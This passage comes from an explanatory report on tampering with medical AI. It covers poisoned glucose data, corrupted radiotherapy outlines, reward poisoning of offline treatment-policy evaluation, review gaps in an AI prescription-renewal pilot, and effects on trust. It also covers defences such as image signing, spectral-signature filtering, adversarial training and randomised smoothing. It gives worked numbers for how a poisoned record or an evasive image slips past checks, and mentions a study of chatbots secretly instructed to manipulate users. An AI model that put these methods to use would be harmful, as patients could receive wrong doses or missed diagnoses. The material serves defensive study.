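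The glucose readings in these attacks were false, like the image in a forged mammogram. The model may still have worked correctly, since a run of high readings is a good reason to predict high glucose. In this design the patient must approve each dose, but the app used for approval has received the same false readings. A finger-prick test would be an independent check.

In *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on real equipment. They placed a commercial glucose sensor in flowing fluid whose glucose level followed a simulated patient's. A phone app then overwrote the sensor's readings with higher ones. The average error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and an open-source insulin controller responded by increasing the dose. The sensor did not flag the false values or shut itself off, as such devices usually do when readings change implausibly.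 The researchers repeated the attack three times, without a real patient or pump, and reported the flaw to the manufacturer.

An accident shows how false readings can harm patients outside the laboratory. Bird and colleagues cite a recall of sensors from one production line that reported glucose levels as too low, so patients had dangerously high levels for days without knowing it. There were reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. Too much insulin can do harm faster, and *GlucOS* (2024) points out that nobody can remove insulin from the body once a pump has delivered it.

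### Radiotherapy plans and treatment policies

In radiotherapy, software outlines the tumour and nearby organs and predicts how the radiation dose should be distributed. *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy* describes uses ranging from research projects to tools already in clinics. Outlining tools can make mistakes even without an attack, for instance when a surgeon has removed an organ, according to *Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*. A corrupted outline could leave part of a tumour untreated or expose healthy tissue to a harmful dose.

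Doctors and physicists normally review each plan. Staff also measure whether the machine delivers the planned dose, but this would not expose a false outline, because the machine would deliver the wrong plan accurately. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) examines how realistic disturbances affect planning models, but there seems to be little published work on deliberate attacks against them.

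Researchers are also developing models that recommend a whole course of treatment. *TECM\** (2025), for example, covers the timing and dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for surgical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These models use reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result. Trying out actions on patients would be dangerous, so developers use records of past treatment. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such data may come from a third party. Someone who changes the recorded outcomes can therefore change which treatment looks best.

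The same records often serve to test the new policy before anyone uses it. A common method estimates its survival rate like this:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ (π / b) · r

For each of the n past patients, r is 1 if the patient survived and 0 if not, b is the probability that doctors would give the treatment the patient received, and π is the probability that the new policy would give it. Suppose doctors gave heparin to 50 of 1,000 similar patients, 30 of the 50 survived, and the new policy would give it to everyone. Each survivor who received heparin then counts 1/0.05 = 20 times, and the estimate is 30 × 20 / 1,000, or 60%. If an attacker changes ten of the 20 deaths recorded among the heparin patients to survivals, altering 1% of all the records, the estimate rises to 80%.

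*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (2024) studies attacks on this kind of test. Policies that depart furthest from doctors' past practice are the most vulnerable, because their estimates rest on only a few past patients. An attacker can also alter the model's inputs during treatment, without touching the records. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which small changes at critical moments pushed a model into a poor series of decisions.

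The 2018 warfarin experiment is still the best evidence on models that recommend a single dose. The median dose change was 139%, but some patients could be in greater danger than that figure suggests. Jagielski and colleagues report that a tenth of the affected patients could have their doses changed by 359%.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval

In early 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews every renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, physicians check only a random sample.

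In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also disclosed that an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", but described harm to typical users as unlikely, which is reasonable because typical users don't attack the system.

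*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, gives figures for the later stages. Physicians review the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. This should reveal a common fault quickly, but a hidden fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing among the first 250. After that, a corrupted renewal for one targeted patient has about a 90% chance of escaping review.

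The limits on the system do more to contain the damage. It can't prescribe an opioid or a drug the patient has never taken, so the most likely harm is that it renews a drug that should have been stopped. It must ask about side effects and interactions and refer conflicting information to a physician, but a false record without contradictions would not trigger that referral. Utah has also approved a 12-month pilot for renewing maintenance drugs in mental health care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

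### How a wrong decision becomes training data

Developers may train the next model on records of wrong decisions. The experiment by Vinas and colleagues shows how this can make a false label look true. Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. If 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, about 65% of the first group would recover, compared with 48% of the second. A model trained on the labels and outcomes alone would learn that the labels predict recovery, which they do only because physicians believed them. A developer could detect this by comparing the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients.

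Missed disease can have a similar effect. Suppose a poisoned model misses 50 of 100 cancers in one group of women, and doctors order no further tests for those 50. By the time the supplier collects new training data, 20 of them have developed symptoms and received a diagnosis. The mammograms of the other 30 go into the training set as "no cancer". Even if the supplier has found and deleted every image the attacker planted, 30% of this group's cancers have false labels in the new training set.

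That share alone would lower the next model's scores rather than reverse them. But the 30 cancers probably resemble one another, since the same model missed them all. Among similar tumours, the share of false labels could be much higher. A diagnosis two years later would correct a false label only if someone linked it to the old mammogram.

A doctor's approval can add to the problem. If a supplier treats every accepted recommendation as correct, bad advice that doctors followed will be labelled as correct in the next round of training. In Judith's case, a false BRCA1 result would lead to a plan without a PARP inhibitor, and the supplier would treat that plan as a good example once her oncologist signed it. Checking the plan against the gene report later would not reveal the error, because the two would agree.

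## What manipulation does to patients' and clinicians' trust

A falsified BRCA1 result can stay in a patient's record for years. Until someone finds it, the patient and her oncologist have no reason to doubt the AI system that used it, and their trust allows the false result to do harm. If the hospital later discovers and announces the attack, they may stop trusting the system. Patients at other hospitals, where nobody has altered any data, may lose trust too.

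### How trust differs from reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on a person, an organisation or a system without checking everything it does, and it usually rests on several beliefs. In an experiment described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people answered questions about whether AI assistants give competent advice, have their users' interests in mind and are honest about their aims. The questions draw on a model of trust in organisations by Mayer and colleagues, who call these qualities ability, benevolence and integrity. An ordinary error mainly casts doubt on ability. If Judith learned that someone had planted the error, she might also wonder whether the people who run the system are honest and care about her safety.

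A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be trusted. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. An oncologist might doubt the software and still approve its treatment plan because the clinic is running late. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Data manipulation makes a system less trustworthy without changing how it looks, so a doctor whose trust was well calibrated before the manipulation may trust the system too much afterward.

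In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured trust and reliance separately. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each, with an AI recommendation that was deliberately wrong in 11. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct. On a seven-point scale, they trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Overall, they accepted 66% of the recommendations, although only 48% were correct.

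No hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong so often, and the participants were playing for points. Still, the result suggests that a hospital can't learn how often its staff would follow corrupted advice by surveying how much they trust an AI system.

### Whom patients trust

A patient will probably never see the software that scores her mammogram, so she has to judge it by the people who use it. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, reports that patients are more likely to trust a system that their doctor endorses, and that doctors are more comfortable with one that colleagues, experts or reputable organisations have validated. Patients in focus groups for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted a doctor to remain responsible for every decision. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it."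 The doctors accepted this but pointed out that they do not control how the systems work.

Data manipulation exploits patients' reliance on doctors to vouch for AI systems. A doctor's endorsement may rest on a validation study from two years ago, which can't reveal that someone altered a scan this morning.

Patients' trust in hospitals may already be lower than doctors expect. In a US survey summarised in University of Michigan's *Adults don’t trust health care to use AI responsibly and without harm*, 65.8% of adults had low trust in their health care system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust in it to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. People who trusted their health care system in general were more likely to expect it to protect them from such harm.

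*Beyond Clinical Risk* (Thompson, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison of doctors, regulators and manufacturers as sources of information about hacking. It asked 2,666 US adults to imagine that they needed a pacemaker and to choose between a model that their doctors could monitor over the internet and an unconnected model that was much harder to hack. Two thirds chose the connected one. Whether the information about hacking came from the doctor, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the manufacturer made no clear difference. Trust in doctors mattered far more. Among the quarter of participants who trusted doctors most, 76.7% chose the connected pacemaker, compared with 52.0% of the quarter who trusted them least.

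AI can also lower trust in doctors. Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings* reports a survey in which 1,276 US adults saw fictitious advertisements for doctors and rated the doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic when the advertisement mentioned AI. A scandal over manipulated data could therefore reduce trust in doctors who had nothing to do with it, though the survey did not test this.

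### From an attack to distrust

For manipulation to change how patients behave, several things have to happen in turn:

| Step | In Judith's case | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Someone falsifies her BRCA1 result | The laboratory corrects it before anyone uses it |
| Discovery | A repeat test gives a different result | Nobody repeats the test, or the laboratory assumes that it mixed up two samples |
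| Disclosure | The hospital tells her and other patients | The hospital stays silent or calls it a technical error |
| Lost trust | She doubts the hospital's AI, or all medical AI | She trusts her oncologist, or never trusted AI in the first place |
| Changed behaviour | She holds back information, refuses AI or avoids care | She needs treatment and has nowhere else to go |

No published study appears to have measured patients' or clinicians' trust after they learned that someone had deliberately altered the data behind a diagnosis. No survey of either group appears to cover this danger specifically. The evidence therefore comes from related situations, such as ordinary AI errors, privacy breaches and deception outside medicine.

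### Before anyone discovers it

An attack that nobody discovers gives people no reason to lose trust. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied how well trust survives when an AI system argues for wrong answers. They showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an answer and an explanation from a language model. In 30 of the 40 cases the answer was wrong, and the model had written an explanation to make it convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on:

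| Ratings | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Trust based on the participant's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |

Across all ratings, trust was about 0.4 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that people trust wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. This conclusion is too strong because the first row mostly leaves out participants who recognised a wrong answer, as they would often have said that they were using their own knowledge.

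The medical result is more worrying, because participants trusted the wrong answers more than the correct ones. They were not doctors, and few could have checked a claim about physiology. The most convincing explanations sounded like an expert's, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. This is a problem for hospitals that hope to earn trust by having AI explain itself, because a false explanation can also increase trust. In a small survey for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases their trust.

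People also trust poor medical advice that nobody has manipulated. The best-known study is by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. An earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the details. The researchers took 150 patients' questions, with doctors' replies, from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI answers. Members of the public then read a selection without knowing who had written which, and rated them from 1 to 5:

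| Answer | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more than the doctors' answers, which is the only clear difference in this table. They trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors'.

The ratings in the table come from 96 people. News stories about the study usually mention 300 participants, which is the total across three experiments. "Low accuracy" includes answers that most of the physicians rated only as "maybe" accurate, as well as wrong ones. Some of the doctors' replies on the website were hurried and full of typing errors, which may have lowered participants' trust in them. The participants also only imagined being the patient. The study still shows that members of the public could not recognise weak medical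 advice by reading it, so they would be unlikely to recognise corrupted advice either.

Clinicians know more than patients but may still not notice manipulation. In Barrit's experiment, only two of the 225 physicians suspected that the AI was steering them. Even people who are looking for manipulation can disagree about where it is. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, two researchers independently labelled the manipulative tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately. A language model did the same task, and its labels hardly agreed with theirs.

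An undiscovered attack might reduce a patient's trust in an honest doctor. MDLinx's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which people consulted a simulated doctor and then saw whether an AI chatbot agreed. Disagreement made them less confident in the doctor's recommendation and more likely to think the doctor lazy, but only when the doctor seemed human-like. If a poisoned model classifies Judith's mammogram as normal and her radiologist correctly insists on a biopsy, she may wonder which of them to believe.

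### After people find out

The closest thing to an experiment on how discovering manipulation affects trust is *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which tested warnings about manipulative chatbots. Each of the 488 participants discussed a topic of their choice with an AI agent secretly instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. The researchers then revealed the instructions and repeated their initial questions about trust in AI assistants in general.

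Comparing the two sets of answers can't show whether an attack on one system damages trust in systems that weren't attacked. Every participant talked to a manipulative agent and learned the truth. No group used an honest agent, so any change in trust could partly reflect the conversation itself. The deception also came from the people who set up the agent, whereas in a hospital the developer and the doctors might be victims too. No experiment has compared whether patients would forgive them for that reason or blame them for failing to protect the data.

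Trust often falls after ordinary errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes cases in which trust declined sharply after people saw an AI system make a mistake, even when the system was performing as well as expected. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* attributes such reactions to a tendency to see a human error as part of learning but an AI error as a sign that the whole system is flawed. That suspicion may be correct if the model has been poisoned, since the same planted error can affect every patient whose data contain the trigger. But it would be wrong if someone had falsified a single scan, because the model may have read the false image accurately.

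Trust sometimes declines less steeply. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the AI had been right. Trust fell by only about 0.03 points per case, or half a point over the whole session, even though more than half of the advice was wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, trust did not fall at all.

Fan and colleagues report a much larger effect, with average trust dropping from 4.1 after one "detected" attack to about 2 after ten in a row. But they never told participants which answers were wrong, and they counted an attack as detected whenever someone rated a wrong answer 1 to 3. Someone who has given ten low ratings in a row probably tends to give low ratings, and would likely give another whatever the AI did. The drop is therefore poor evidence of how discovering an attack changes trust.

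To study how disclosure affects behaviour, Thompson and colleagues asked all their participants to imagine that they had the connected pacemaker and had just learned of a security flaw in it. Patients could have the internet connection switched off, which would protect them from hackers but end the remote monitoring. About 45% said they were likely to do so, and about as many said they were unlikely to. The answer depended strongly on what a hacker could do. When the danger was stolen data, 31.2% said they were likely to disconnect, compared with 52.7% when it was physical harm.

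It also depended on how likely an attack seemed:

| Likelihood of an attack, as first described | Likelihood after the flaw was found | Likely to disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 33.9% |
| Low | Uncertain | 38.7% |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | 45.2% |
| Low | High | 52.1% |
| Uncertain | High | 52.8% |

Most people stuck to their first choice. Of those who picked the connected pacemaker, 61.4% were unlikely to switch off the connection.

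The study concerned a hypothetical device with a flaw that nobody had yet exploited. If its results carry over to diagnostic AI, a falsified diagnosis should alarm patients more than a leak of their records, because it could physically harm them. A hospital that can't say how many patients an attack has affected may also lose more trust than one that can. Both points are inferences.

Reports of an attack can attract publicity even if no attack happened. The unsupported story that chest X-rays were altered at an NHS trust could worry patients in the east of England as much as a true one, and hospitals there would struggle to disprove it because the trust is unnamed.

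### Who gets the blame

When medical care goes wrong, the public seems to judge hospitals more harshly if AI was involved. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* with two sets of vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases. In the first set, 299 people, nearly all in Britain, read about an adverse event (an injury caused by medical care rather than by the disease) that involved a doctor alone, AI alone or both. They rated the hospital's responsibility at 4.67 for the doctor alone, 5.10 for the doctor with AI and 5.80 for AI alone. They were also more likely to say they would complain or take legal action when AI was involved.

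The second part, with 602 people, varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* explains the arrangements, and the study's supplement gives the average ratings, where a higher number is worse for the hospital:

| Who did the work | Responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
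| AI, with limited oversight by a doctor | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| AI first, then a doctor reviewed the output | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Doctor used AI as part of an independent assessment | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a doctor review the AI's output did little for the hospital's reputation. The ratings for this arrangement were slightly lower than for AI alone, but the differences could be due to chance. Many hospitals work this way, including Judith's, where the radiologist looks at the mammogram after the software has scored it. Blame fell to about the level for a doctor alone only when the doctor made an independent assessment.

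The public's judgement is sensible, because doctors who see the AI's suggestion first are more likely to follow it when it is wrong. An independent assessment is therefore a better safeguard. The Cambridge article, however, suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could present AI this way without changing how its doctors work, and its patients would then trust a check that its doctors barely perform.

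Choi and colleagues measured blame, not trust, and their vignettes did not involve an attacker. If someone falsified a hospital's data, people might sympathize with the hospital as a victim, or they might see poor security as a further reason to blame it.

The risk of blame also affects clinicians. In a study reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 mock jurors considered cases in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. According to the lead researcher, missing something that AI has correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. A radiologist who has lost trust in a system after an attack may therefore keep following it. In a later mock-jury study, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*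 (2026), jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice.

### Do patients hold back information or avoid care?

Surveys show that some patients withhold information from their doctors because they worry about the security of their records. In *The Role of Health Care Experience and Consumer Information Efficacy*, which used a US survey from 2011 and 2012, 12.3% of adults said they had withheld information for this reason. *Association between patient-provider communication and withholding information due to privacy concerns* found a similar share, 10.8%, among 7,738 women surveyed between 2011 and 2018.

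It is less clear that security worries cause patients to withhold information. People who rated their care as fair or poor were almost three times as likely to withhold information for this reason as those who rated it excellent (23.9% against 8.4%), and whether the doctor used electronic records made no difference. Women who communicated well with their doctors were less likely to withhold information. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor* analysed the 2011 survey again, along with one from 2014, and accounted for more of these other factors. It found no link between concern about record security and withholding information in either year, although an earlier analysis of the 2011 data had found one.

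Patients also withhold information for other reasons. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 US adults. Most had withheld at least one kind of medically relevant information, often because they did not want a doctor to judge them or tell them how harmful their behaviour was.

None of these surveys compares patients before and after a real breach. *Effect of Patient-Physician Relationship on Withholding Information Behavior* mentions breaches as a possible reason for withholding information but does not test it. There is even less evidence that people avoid care. *Physician privacy concerns when disclosing patient data for public health purposes* cites older figures that 15% to 17% of US adults had changed their behaviour to protect their health privacy, but those changes include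 going to another doctor, which is not avoiding care.

Patients might also respond differently to data manipulation than to a privacy breach. A patient who fears a leak can protect herself by telling the hospital less, but that doesn't stop someone from falsifying her gene test. If Judith learned of an attack, it would make more sense for her to ask another laboratory to repeat the test, or to get a second opinion from a doctor who looks at the original slides. Many such requests would be expensive, but they would also uncover errors. Studies of privacy breaches are therefore a weak guide to how patients would react to manipulation.

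Distrust of AI can reduce the quality of the data it receives. The Cambridge article describes a 2026 experiment, by Reis and colleagues in *Nature Health*, in which people reported symptoms for a fictional medical problem. Those who believed they were writing to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. A publicized attack could therefore reduce the accuracy of a symptom checker that was not attacked, because patients would tell it less. The experiment involved no attack, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

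### What too little trust costs

People can't benefit from an AI system they refuse to use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the mammograms without it, and produced no more false alarms. At those rates, screening with AI would find 67 more cancers per 1,000 women with breast cancer.

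An attacker could cancel out this gain. If a is the share of cancers whose mammograms someone has attacked, and all of these are missed, the share found with AI is:

80.5% × (1 − a)

This equals 73.8% when a = 1 − 73.8/80.5, or about 8.3%. Below that level, women would still be better off with AI, at least by this measure.

The attacker would have to alter the mammograms of 83 of every 1,000 women with cancer. An attacker who did not know which women had cancer would have to alter about 8.3% of all mammograms, which means those of about 4,400 of the roughly 53,000 women whose mammograms were read with AI in the trial. Malicious software in the image archive could do that, but a single technician working by hand probably could not.

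The 8.3% depends on the kind of attack. An adversarial perturbation leaves the tumour visible, and radiologists in the trial still read the mammograms, so they would catch some of the attacked cancers. If they caught half, the gain would disappear only at about 22%. A forged image that hides the tumour would deceive radiologists with or without AI, so at 8.3%, screening without AI would find only 67.7% of cancers and AI would keep most of its advantage.

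The calculation also treats the trial's two percentages as exact and counts only cancers found at screening. Each additional cancer found does not necessarily mean a life saved. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The calculation leaves out a benefit of AI, which cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% in interim results.

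Distrust can reduce cancer detection as much as an attack can, even when no attack occurs. If 8.3% of women with cancer skipped screening because they no longer trusted it, the share of cancers found would also drop from 80.5% to 73.8%. Nobody knows whether a publicised attack would keep that many women away.

Hospitals could also overreact to an attack. Suppose ten screening programmes each see 1,000 women with cancer a year, and an attack at one of them hides 5% of its cancers. That programme misses about 40 cancers it would otherwise have found. If the other nine then switch off their AI for a year, they miss about 600. Switching off would be a poor decision if the attacker had altered images in one hospital's archive, since the other nine would be unaffected. If all ten programmes had bought the same model and someone had poisoned its training data, switching it off until the supplier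 found the cause could be right.

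## Preventing and detecting manipulated data

After an attack, a hospital has to find out whether someone altered images in its own archive or the data its supplier used to train the model. This is much easier if the hospital and the supplier already kept records of where their data came from. They can also make tampering harder at each point between the scanner and the treatment plan, although no single measure protects every point.

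### Who can add or change data

Hospitals store and exchange scans using a standard called DICOM. Before a program sends images to a server or fetches them, it gives its name. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026) points out that this name is sent unencrypted, so an attacker can easily imitate it, and that most servers then accept commands without further checks. The standard doesn't require servers to control who may do what. A server open to the internet may therefore accept a falsified scan from a stranger.

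Hospitals can take medical image servers off the open internet, use cryptographic certificates to verify each scanner's identity, and give each account only the rights it needs. The main cost is replacing or shielding old equipment that can't use certificates. These measures don't stop tampering by a technician whose job is to add images. To detect tampering by insiders, a hospital needs a log of every change, stored where the people whose changes it records can't edit it.

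Building a model in-house does not solve the problem either. Abtahi and colleagues point out that the same insiders can access the training data, and that in-house teams usually start from public models and have fewer security specialists than a large supplier.

### Signing images at capture

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a file. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one pixel produces a completely different code. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) recommends calculating a checksum when an image is captured and recalculating it regularly, mainly to catch storage faults. Many archives still use MD5, an older and faster method for which attackers can construct two different files with the same checksum. Even with a stronger method, an attacker who can replace both the image and its stored checksum can avoid detection.

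A digital signature closes that gap with a pair of keys:

signature = Sign(private key, checksum of image + patient + time)

The scanner keeps the private key secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If the signature method is secure, an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a forged image. When Mirsky's team intercepted CT scans on a hospital network, signatures from the scanner would have exposed every alteration if the archive had checked the signatures. The signature has to cover the patient's details as well as the image, because otherwise an attacker could replace Judith's mammogram with a correctly signed one from a healthy woman.

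The earlier the signature is added, the more tampering it can reveal. *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation* (2026) proposes creating it inside the sensor that makes the measurement:

| Protection | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum stored at upload | Changes to the stored image | Changes before upload, or by someone who can also replace the checksum |
| Signature from the scanner | Changes on the network or in the archive | False patient details typed in at the scanner, malicious scanner software |
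| Signature from the sensor | Changes by the scanner's own software | A genuine recording of the wrong person |

Sensor signatures would be harder to use for CT than for photographs. A CT scanner calculates each image from thousands of X-ray measurements, so a signature on the measurements does not cover the image the radiologist sees. The software that calculates the image would have to sign it too.

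Routine processing causes a similar difficulty, because compressing an image or removing a patient's name changes the file and breaks the signature. Each program that makes a legitimate change therefore has to record and sign it. These signed entries form the data's provenance, a verifiable record of where it came from and who changed it. C2PA, an industry standard for photographs and other media, can also link this record to an image through a watermark or a code based on the image's appearance, which can survive compression. But *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how attackers can craft a different image with the same code, which links it to the original's genuine record. They can also remove an image's record and attach a new one with altered claims, signed with another key.

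A valid signature shows who vouched for an image, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) stresses that it does not prove the content is true. For example, a clinic that exaggerates findings to get paid can sign its own false report. RSNA suggests linking each signature to the technologist who took the image and adding an invisible watermark, so that investigators would at least know whom to ask.

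Signatures could help more with Judith's gene test than with her mammogram, because the hospital can detect a false result in a referral letter only by checking it against the laboratory's original report. If the laboratory signed that report, the hospital's software could compare the letter with it and flag the contradiction.

### Screening examples before training

Most existing scans have no signature, so developers also look for suspicious examples in the data itself. For imaging models, Abtahi and colleagues recommend a method called spectral signatures, which has nothing to do with cryptography. The developer first trains a model on the suspect data and then examines the features it has learned. Genuine images with the same label differ from one another in many ways, but 250 poisoned images with the same mark all differ from the rest in the same way. The program gives each image a score:

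outlier score = (v · (h − h̄))²

Here h is the image's list of features, h̄ is the average for all images with the same label, and v is the direction in which those features vary most. The developer removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Filtering out training images whose features lie far from the average roughly doubles the computation needed for training, and some of the discarded images will belong to real patients with unusual anatomy. An attacker who knows the method can evade it by choosing poisoned images whose features lie close to the average. The method may also fail when the attacker mislabels scans from one group of patients without adding a mark, because those scans have no artificial feature in common.

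Synthetic images are also a problem for anyone who accepts outside data. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a repository that automatically screens chest X-rays on arrival, and a submitter who picks the most convincing fakes from a large pool. If the screening catches 95% of fakes, a submitter who tests 10,000 of them against a copy of the screening program will find about 500 that pass, twice the 250 in the mammogram example.

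Such screening measures only how unusual an image looks compared with a reference set, so it can't establish that a machine captured the image from a real patient. The paper therefore proposes recording each image's origin separately and marking it as unknown when there is no evidence for it, even if the image looks normal. A repository could then exclude images of unknown origin, but for now doing so would remove much of its data.

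### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training prepares a model for perturbations by attacking it throughout its training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues described it in 2017 as a contest between two calculations, known as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner calculation simulates an attack by searching for the change δ, no larger than ε at any pixel, that most increases the model's error J on image x with label y. The outer calculation trains the model by adjusting its parameters θ to minimize the average of these worst-case errors.

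The inner search makes training much slower. With a ten-step attack, the program calculates ten gradients to find the change and one more to update the model, so each update takes 11 gradients instead of one. A network that normally takes six hours to train would need almost three days.

Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary images. For example, a pixel might be on average 0.003 brighter than the midpoint in cancers and 0.003 darker in healthy tissue. Thousands of such small differences together can be strong evidence, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.004 can reverse them all. A model trained to withstand this attack learns to ignore these differences, so it can't use them as evidence even when an image hasn't been altered.

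In 2024, Wiedeman and Wang measured this loss of accuracy in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs). Adversarial training made the models more resistant to attacks but lowered accuracy slightly on clean single-channel ECGs and considerably on clean twelve-channel ones. They also tested a method that needs less computation, in which the networks in an ensemble were trained to rely on different features and each received a different frequency band. This method preserved accuracy on clean ECGs. Training the networks to use different features added about ten minutes to nearly six hours of training per network, and splitting the frequencies added no noticeable time.

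The method that needed less computation mainly made it easier to detect when the ensemble's output was uncertain. Under attack, the ensemble's networks disagreed more often, and a hospital could send the traces they disagreed on to a doctor. This is a more modest goal than classifying every attacked trace correctly, but it may suit hospitals better because a doctor is usually available to decide.

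Adversarial training did not appear to reduce accuracy in a newer study, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026). Its three models classify breast tissue samples from 30 measurements, and all three had an AUROC above 0.99 on clean data, including the one trained on attacked examples. But this task was so easy that even the simplest model was almost perfect, so the result is weak evidence about mammograms.

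An informed attacker can simply make a change that the training did not cover, such as a forgery that redraws a small area completely.

### Guarantees within a stated size of change

A model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one. For some models, developers can prove that no change to the input below a certain size will alter the answer.

The proof is easy for the linear mammogram model. The absolute values of its 50,000 weights average 0.01, so they add up to 500. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the score can fall by at most 500 × ε. Judith's score is +3, so no attack can make it negative if ε is below 0.006, or about one and a half steps on a 256-level brightness scale.

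Deep networks need a less direct method. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published a strong version of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to thousands of copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. (It is unrelated to blurring, which failed to protect Gabriel and Yusuf's X-ray model.) If there are two possible answers and the model gives the more common one for a share p of the copies, that answer can't change while the alteration is smaller than:

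r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, such as 1.28 for 90%. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. When σ is 0.25 and p is 90%, r is 0.32.

That is a small allowance:

| Alteration | Size | Covered by the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 pixels change by 0.001 | 0.22 | Yes |
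| All 50,000 pixels change by 0.004, as in the attacks by Joel and colleagues | 0.89 | No |
| A forger changes a patch of 20 by 20 pixels by 0.5 | 10 | No |

Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide fine detail, such as the tiny specks of calcium that can be the only sign of an early cancer in a mammogram. The method also has to run the model thousands of times for each image. And the guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so it can also apply to an image that the model has wrongly classified as normal.

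### Limiting one hospital's influence

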